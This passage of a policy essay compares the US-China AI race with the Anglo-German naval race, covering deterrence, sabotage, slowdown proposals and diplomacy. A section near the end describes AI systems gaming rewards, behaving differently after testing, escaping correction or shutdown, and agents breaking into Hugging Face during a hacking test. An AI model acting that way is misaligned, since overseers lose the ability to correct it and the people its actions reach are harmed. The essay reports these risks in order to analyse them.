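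The idea of a race has also taken hold in Washington. In 2024 the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and President Donald Trump's September 2026 declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

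A government can try to stay ahead of China in technology generally without racing to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that most American politicians wanted only to stay ahead. American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it expected the chips to decide who dominated the world.

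### A lead of months

A country that builds the best AI model of the year has a lead, but it may not be able to make its rivals do anything. A decisive strategic advantage would be a lead so large and general that its holder could impose its will on every rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* uses the term "DSA-AI" for a system that would provide such an advantage, because the promise of that kind of AI drives the race.

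*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the possible military gains into two levels. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could defeat its enemies in most kinds of fighting but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power and water systems. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Britain's lead in battleships was a narrower advantage than either of these.

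A short lead could briefly produce a very large gap in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country is six months ahead of another. Both make progress at the normal rate until AI systems take over their research, which then goes ten times as fast. In the six months after the leader reaches this point, it makes five years' worth of normal progress, while its rival makes half a year's worth and then reaches the same point. The gap has grown from half a year's work to five years' work, but the rival needs only another six months to get to where the leader is now.

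If the rival keeps following the same path, it stays six months behind however fast both go. The leader therefore has six months to use each new capability before the rival has it too. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would need more chips or better methods than the rival, or would have to use those months to stop the rival from catching up. If the rival stole the leader's models, the leader would have even less time.

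### From faster research to military power

The argument for a decisive advantage has four main steps, and so far there is good evidence only for part of the first.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Some, because AI agents already do much of the engineering |
| The leader pulls further ahead | Little, because rivals may copy or steal its methods |
| The lead becomes military superiority | None on the scale the argument needs |
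| Rivals cannot resist | None |

Rendall and colleagues think that the use of AI agents in engineering may be the start of a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, which would be equivalent to a million human researchers. They point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would happen in a year. But today's systems mostly assist human researchers, and it is still unknown how much faster research would go without humans. Experiments also need chips and electricity, and adding researchers would not immediately provide more of either.

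The leader could pull away only if the speed-up were sudden. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, other countries can start their own projects and keep roughly level. They can also spy. The Soviet Union obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, and a trained AI model is a computer file that a thief can copy.

The third step depends on work outside the computer. If an AI found a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of production details and teach an army to use the drones. Those people would have conflicting interests and private information, and Fearon, in a chapter of RAND's collection, doubts that any intelligence could remove those obstacles.

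Others expect the obstacles to matter less. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress. But the leader would benefit only from what it built and deployed in that year.

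Each step depends on the one before. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time. An argument with plausible steps can therefore have an unlikely conclusion. A 24 per cent risk would still be large enough to worry any government, including China's.

### How an AI lead could fail as Britain's did

Britain's lead in battleships could not settle the Balkan quarrel that led to war in 1914, and an American lead in AI might likewise have little bearing on the crisis that drew the United States into a war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how smaller wars might draw in great powers. It cites a count of 61 wars and other armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have great-power backers on opposite sides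 for the first time, and six outside states are involved in Sudan.

They calculate the risk by multiplying the number of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that diplomacy fails to calm it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five smaller conflicts begin each year, that great powers join one in five on opposite sides, that one in ten of those escalates, and that diplomacy fails one time in five. The risk is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent a year, which adds up to about one in three over twenty years. A country's lead in AI is not a term in the calculation, but it could raise or lower the chance of escalation. AI might give leaders better information in a crisis, or leave them less time to think.

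A lead also deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Before 1914 anyone could count the battleships in a harbour. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Suppose one country's AI has found a way to shut down another's air defences. If the first country proves it, the second can repair the weakness, but if the first keeps it secret, the second may go into a crisis believing its defences work. Both may then expect to win, which Fearon says is one way rational governments end up at war.

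In RAND's collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument requires the racers to be open with each other, but countries racing for a military advantage have strong reasons to be secretive.

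Even when rivals can see a country's lead, they may know little about when that country would use it. In July 1914 Berlin knew how many battleships Britain had but not whether Britain would fight for France. Similarly, China might be sure how capable America's AI is without knowing whether the United States would fight for Taiwan.

### Superintelligence as more than one weapon

The comparison with battleships has an obvious weakness. Dreadnoughts could do only a few things, and they could not reach Germany's army. Superintelligence might improve every weapon at once, along with the factories that make them and the decisions about how to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and suggest that the only country to have it might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

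The American atomic monopoly is not evidence against this point either, because American planners did not expect their few bombs to stop the Soviet army. A country with superintelligence might be able to stop such an army as well as destroy the cities behind it.

If a lead were that broad, it would matter much less which crisis led to war. The leader's threats would also be easier to believe, because it would risk little by carrying them out. Britain's threat to fight for Belgium was doubtful partly because a war on the continent would be so damaging. The same threat from a country that could win in a week, with few losses, would be much harder to dismiss.

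But the more decisive the expected lead, the stronger a rival's reason to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make racing look necessary also make it very dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A government that believed this about a rival's project would see it as a threat to its survival and might risk a war to stop it.

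They also point out that superintelligence could give such an advantage over China or Russia only if it could stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Whether the naval comparison fails depends largely on whether superintelligence could do this.

### Nuclear deterrence against superintelligence

Fearon doubts that a decisive lead in AI would bring security. In the RAND chapter he uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons have changed the position of weak states. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, and the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads. Before 1945 a country like that would have been nearly helpless without a powerful ally. Now it is fairly safe from invasion as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, North Korea would still have those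 weapons.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy its enemy's weapons first or to build an almost perfect defence. To destroy the weapons first, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 targets and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 13 per cent. Even if each attack has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one target survives.

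A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable many weapons at once, in which case this calculation would no longer apply. Fearon replies that governments already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could isolate them further. They could also send launch orders in codes printed on paper. If an attack did work, the effect would be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

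Even a perfect missile defence would not make a country secure. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, partly because it fears American missile defences. A threatened country might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, or hide them on the seabed. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, the threatened country could keep its own in a lake, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.

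Some of these measures would preserve deterrence but make everyone less safe, including the leading country. A nuclear device hidden near an American port would be much harder to control than a missile in a Chinese silo. It could go off by accident, or thieves could find it. An American lead in AI would bring Americans little security if it persuaded other countries to hide bombs in the United States.

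Rendall and colleagues think it may be impossible to say what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons. They compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define an intelligence that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

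They are right that nobody can rule out a method that no human has thought of. But the human leaders of the country with the superintelligence would have to trust the method. They could not test a disarming strike beforehand, and one surviving submarine could destroy several of their cities. An AI might assure them that the strike would work, but they would have little ability to check this independently. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger as a reason for leaders to hesitate than as a proof that the strike is impossible.

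He compares a war between great powers under nuclear deterrence to an auction in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives up. The side that cares more about the dispute may outlast a rival with better conventional forces. A lead in AI would not make Taiwan matter more to the United States or less to China.

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if the strike would never work. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that governments act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can do. He and Brundage both worry that a government might strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless.

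### Sabotage and preventive attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. In their view, no great power would allow another to gain a strategic monopoly, so any country that tries must expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and say the leading AI powers are already in this position.

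Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks that a rival could make on a country's AI project. The rival might begin by spying on the project's engineers, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, or fire missiles at the data centre. A country could build its data centres underground, but this would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think missiles would be necessary, because hacking and sabotage should be enough.

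Analysts at RAND have criticised this plan. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

The early years of the naval race also suggest that fear of such an attack may not stop a country determined to build. Tirpitz kept building although German leaders feared a British strike on their unfinished fleet. But secret cyberattacks would be less risky for the attacker than a naval raid, so governments might be more willing to use them.

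Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state with AGI would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a state without AGI would be to attack to prevent a monopoly.

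This finding counts against the claim that a lead brings security. The United States might be tempted to attack as its lead ran out, though most of the debate is about whether China would attack an American project. Truman's government rejected preventive war, but a later government with a better plan for winning might choose it.

The decision to attack depends heavily on what the rival believes. Suppose it counts both a nuclear war and domination by the leader as a loss of 100, and that any attack carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. The table gives its expected losses, using numbers invented for the purpose:

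| Rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will dominate it | Loss if it waits | Loss if it attacks and stops the project half the time | Loss if it attacks and stops the project a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| 20 per cent | 20 | 19 | 23.5 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 32.5 | 43.8 |

In the middle row, for example, an attack that works half the time carries an expected loss of 10 from the risk of nuclear war, plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 from the chance that the leader still comes to dominate. The rival does better to wait at 10 per cent, and to attack at 50 per cent even if the attack will probably fail. At 20 per cent, the choice depends on how likely the attack is to work.

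Rendall and colleagues suspect that governments are still near the top of such a table. Many politicians think superintelligence is science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. That could change quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

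Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on exercises they ran at RAND. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries losing the race regularly went to war with the leader. Players in a game do not risk their own cities, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do. But it suggests that people who accept the claims made for superintelligence may persuade themselves to attack.

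Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, if it could hide its progress, or if China expected to win the race itself. If its rivals did not understand this, there would be no race to win. It would be very difficult to hide a project that needed huge amounts of electricity and many of the world's best chips. If China expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to have much of a lead.

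The main disagreements are over nuclear deterrence and how readily a rival would attack:

| | Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence? | Would a rival attack first? |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | They assume so, because the case for racing requires it | The risk is high enough to make racing unwise |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Possibly | Yes, probably by sabotage |
| Burdette and Demelash | They consider what would follow if AGI transformed the balance of power | Probably not, and a state with a monopoly is the likelier attacker |
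| Fearon | Very unlikely | He worries more about terrorism and subversion |
| Rendall and colleagues | Nobody can know | Probably not yet, but more likely if AI progress suddenly accelerates |

Fearon and the RAND study seem most accurate about the present, because no government behaves as if its survival depended on stopping a foreign data centre. But their reassurance that rivals will not try to stop the leader depends partly on doubt about what superintelligence could do. A government that races because it has no such doubt cannot rely on that reassurance.

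### What the winner would do with a year

In the essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks advocates of a race what happens after they win. In Gwern's example, the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, knows more about how to build it, and has every reason to hurry.

The United States could hack Chinese AI projects to slow them down, but it would have to keep doing so for years and eventually hack other countries' projects too. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, but China has a veto in the Security Council. It could share the technology in return for concessions, which would end its lead. Or it could do nothing and enjoy very fast economic growth until China also had AGI. The United States would then be richer, but China would still be its rival.

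Gwern also rejects leaving the problem to the AGI, because a cleverer adviser will not help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build its own atomic bomb. Gwern says this was in theory a viable way to keep the American nuclear monopoly, but was never going to happen. AI Frontiers notes that the bomb gave the United States great influence, but that the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and one in two.

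Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to negotiate from strength and set up an international regime for safe AI. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting the regime, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an administration with so little interest in AI safety would use its lead to set up such a regime.

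Gwern asks who "you" are when people say what you would do with a lead, since the people who propose a plan may not be the ones who carry it out. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an AI might obey whoever controlled it. A lead that protected the United States from China could therefore leave Americans less secure against their own government.

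A short lead could still be useful for defence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for the new weapons that AI might give its enemies. Britain used its naval lead in much the same way, to protect itself rather than to stop Germany from having a fleet. A country that wanted a lead only for defence could answer Gwern, and its rivals would have less reason to attack it.

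### Losing control of the winning system

Unlike Churchill with the Grand Fleet, the builder of a superintelligence would have to worry that the system might pursue aims of its own. Engineers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system may learn to get the reward in a way they did not intend. It may also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. If it were far more capable than its makers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. While pursuing some other goal, it could take resources that people needed, and so harm them without hating them.

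Rendall and colleagues say there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to get a reward. They cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR (2026) concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI contained the agents, but the incident shows that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems without intending any attack. It does not show that a superintelligence would try to take over.

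Estimates of the larger danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that lets AI systems take over AI research at full speed would probably lose control of them. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists briefly feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

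The AI that could win a race would also be the hardest to control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require AI's abilities to grow extremely fast, leaving engineers little time to develop new safeguards. The system would also have to act on its own and be able to defeat the armed forces of a great power. If it escaped control, the country that built it could not count on its own army to stop it.

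Aschenbrenner regards this danger as a reason to get ahead. A country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to slow down and make its systems safe, whereas two countries level with each other could not. This is a good argument for a safety margin, but the leader can't also use those months to gain a military advantage. If it is a year ahead and spends nine months on safety, it has three months left for that. A government that expected the military advantage to decide everything would be the most tempted to spend less time on safety.

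Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers the resulting Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer because it appears to halve the chance of a disastrous outcome.

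The comparison leaves out the risk of war. If racing also brought a chance of a ruinous war greater than about 11 per cent, its total risk would rise from 10 per cent to above the 20 per cent risk of holding back, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The risk of holding back could also fall below 10 per cent if China were less likely to build superintelligence when the United States held back, and racing would then be more dangerous even without a war.

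## How a race in AI could end

Germany stopped trying to match Britain's fleet because it was short of money, expected Britain to answer any increase, could count how far behind it was, and wanted the money for its army. China's position in AI is different. American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones, but China can copy some of their work cheaply, and nobody knows exactly how large the American lead is. Chinese leaders also expect AI to help with their other aims, so they have less reason to choose between AI and those aims.

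China is therefore unlikely to give up as Germany did. An agreement to limit the most capable AI also looks unlikely soon. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to the American government, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither had promised to slow down.

### The cost of keeping up

Ferguson considers what would follow if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invested between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years, an average of $200 billion to $450 billion a year each. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year. On Ferguson's figures, the average American company would spend 11 to 25 times as much. The comparison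 is rough because Alibaba's plan is older and because it leaves out spending by other Chinese companies and the Chinese state.

Anthropic made a similar estimate in May 2026, in a statement that Ferguson quotes. It said that America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it competes with Chinese companies and wants those restrictions.

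American companies might have to cut back before their Chinese rivals if AI brings in too little revenue, even though these figures might suggest that China will run out of money first. American AI depends mainly on private investors, who could lose confidence, whereas Germany paid for its battleships with taxes and government loans. Ferguson reckons that an investment of $9 trillion would have to earn about $900 billion a year in profit, which would take some $2.7 trillion in revenue.

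The American government could step in, but its own finances are weak. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and Ferguson cites a projection that it will spend twice as much on interest as on defence by 2036. He concludes that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone. Many Americans also object to the data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures he cites.

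China's main shortage is chips. Germany could have ordered more battleships from its own yards if it had had more money, but China cannot legally buy the best American chips at any price. Ferguson notes that it also lacks the machines to make advanced chips cheaply in large numbers. It does have plenty of electricity, and it builds data centres faster than the United States.

### Whether China can count on being outbuilt

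Churchill announced a rule for how many ships Britain would build for each one Germany added, and he kept to it. No such rule connects American spending on AI to Chinese spending. American companies invest largely to beat each other, so they would probably carry on if China slowed down, and China would therefore gain little by holding back.

The American government has also sent mixed signals. It loosened its controls on chip exports several times, then tightened them in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A Chinese official could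 reasonably believe that Washington wants to win but doubt that it will keep the same policy for ten years.

### Why a follower can keep going

No measure of a lead in AI is as clear as the ratio of sixteen to ten in battleships. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that other developers, including foreign ones, would match Mythos, its model for finding weaknesses in software, within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson thought OpenAI might have matched it already. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in making chips. Anthropic and Bessent could both be right, because a country can be close behind in models and far behind in making the chips that run them.

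Uncertainty about the size of the gap makes it easier to keep racing. A Chinese laboratory that thinks it is six months behind may expect to catch up with one good idea. If it knew it was several years behind, it might do something else.

Copying also helps a follower more in AI than it did in the naval race. German engineers knew how to build a dreadnought in 1907, but Germany still had to pay for the steel, guns and labour for each ship. Most of the cost of a new AI model comes before it is finished, and a rival that steals the finished model can avoid that cost. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this without permission.

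For example, a new generation of models might cost the leader 100 to develop and be worth 40 to the follower. The follower would quit if it had to do all the work itself. But if it could get something almost as good a year later for 20, it would gain 20 with each generation and could stay in the race indefinitely without ever leading.

The follower still needs chips to run what it copies, so China could have a model almost as good as the best American one and still be far weaker. If both countries had the same model and the United States had 11 times the computing power, it could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. That might decide a contest that depended on the number of copies, such as searching millions of computers for weaknesses.

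### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence, although many Americans think they are winning that race. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in the story.

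Official Chinese plans put more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025 the government's "AI Plus" plan called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, models that anyone can download. He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries.

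A government that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give away their best models. But China might do so for competitive reasons, because free models take customers from American companies and earn goodwill in poorer countries. It could also stop once the models became powerful enough to be worth keeping secret.

Some evidence supports the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The analyst Kitsch Liao says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a government is doing. Tirpitz concealed early shipbuilding contracts from his own chancellor, and the Soviet Union built its first bomb in secret.

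On balance, the evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI generally and has not staked everything on superintelligence. If so, Washington may be waiting for China to give up something it has not attempted. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

China's choices in AI only partly resemble Germany's choice between a fleet and an army. Money spent on a battleship did nothing for the German army, whereas a better AI model could help Chinese factories, hospitals and armed forces. But a company must choose whether to use its chips to train new models or to run existing ones. A Chinese government short of chips might decide to run existing models throughout the economy and fall behind in training new ones. That would be the closest parallel to Germany's decision to favour its army over its fleet after 1912.

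### How to recognise a concession

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a country had conceded an AI race. A laboratory that discovers a cheaper way to train models may buy fewer chips while making faster progress. The table gives some signs that would help to tell the possibilities apart:

| What is happening | What outsiders might see | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | Smaller training runs and fewer new chips | Researchers and chips move to other work and stay there, even when more money or chips become available |
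| Pause | Training stops | The company keeps its staff and chips and says what must happen before it restarts |
| Change of method | Less spending on the largest training runs | Research continues and new models keep improving |
| Tacit restraint | Both countries slow down | Each speeds up again if the other does |

China's small orders for the H200 show how hard it is to tell whether a rival is still racing. They could mean that Chinese companies had lost interest in building the largest models. Bessent attributed them to China's attempt to develop its own chips, which would make the small orders part of its effort to compete.

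An AI concession would also be easier to reverse than a naval one. If Germany had gone back to ordering four capital ships a year in 1914, the extra ships would have taken about three years to finish, and British officers would have seen them under construction. A company could restart training on idle chips within days, so its rival would have good reason to keep spending even after the company stopped.

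### Whether China would accept American dominance

In 2024 Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", with the Soviet Union as the precedent. It gave up its empire in eastern Europe without fighting the United States, so perhaps China would also accept that it had lost.

But the Soviet Union under Gorbachev kept its nuclear weapons and Germany kept its army, so neither had to trust a rival with its survival. China would have to if the United States gained a lead in AI that could overcome even nuclear weapons.

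China would probably accept a moderate American lead more readily than a decisive one. It could tolerate slower research or less capable models if it were sure that no American system could disarm it. Advocates of dominance may therefore make China less likely to concede when they promise that the loser will be at the winner's mercy.

A rival's acceptance of second place might not last, as Russia's attack on Ukraine showed. If China accepted second place because it was short of chips, it could change its mind once it had enough.

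### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei asked companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, agents with the wrong aims might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

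Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like the access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei said this would need government help because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and training could continue during all three steps.

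Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He supported limits on selling China chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Without these, the United States could lose much of its lead if it slowed down. If it were 12 months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while China worked at full speed, its lead would shrink to 6 months.

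But these measures also give China a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Churchill's proposed naval holidays had a similar weakness, because a year without building would have preserved the British lead. Amodei does ask American companies to act first, which Churchill never asked of British shipyards, but China would face the chip restrictions whether or not it slowed down.

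Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow its pace and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected it. Romero thinks the United States could safely slow down because China is so far behind. If he is right, Trump is holding on to a bigger lead than the country needs, but nobody can measure the lead well enough to be sure.

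Another objection concerns who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and, in his view, winning the commercial race. A company in that position might gain from a slowdown that kept its competitors behind. Outside evaluators could check whether companies were keeping their promises, but that would not make the promises strict enough.

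In November Amodei set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei's five proposals for legislation as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set an example of good practice, which encourages other companies to race too. He also thinks the example is still far from good enough.

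On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior intelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

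Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the competition to continue.

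The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments still had to decide which military actions counted as major and how involved a human would have to be.

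An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI takes part in the decision but may not control it. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

The understanding builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that agreement in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but so far it is known mainly from what Bessent told a television interviewer.

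None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". It is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than the naval treaty of 1922. A hotline can help prevent an accidental war, but both countries kept building missiles for years after they set theirs up.

Trump's statements on regulating AI were mixed. After the summit he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety, according to Frudd. But in his speech at Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with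 tariffs still to settle.

### The case for arms control

Ferguson argued in June 2026 that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI at once. In the Cold War, he writes, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its long-range nuclear forces until it had caught up. He thinks China, by contrast, has an interest in negotiating now, because being behind makes it vulnerable to an American attack. The United States would also benefit, since it could avoid a race it cannot comfortably afford.

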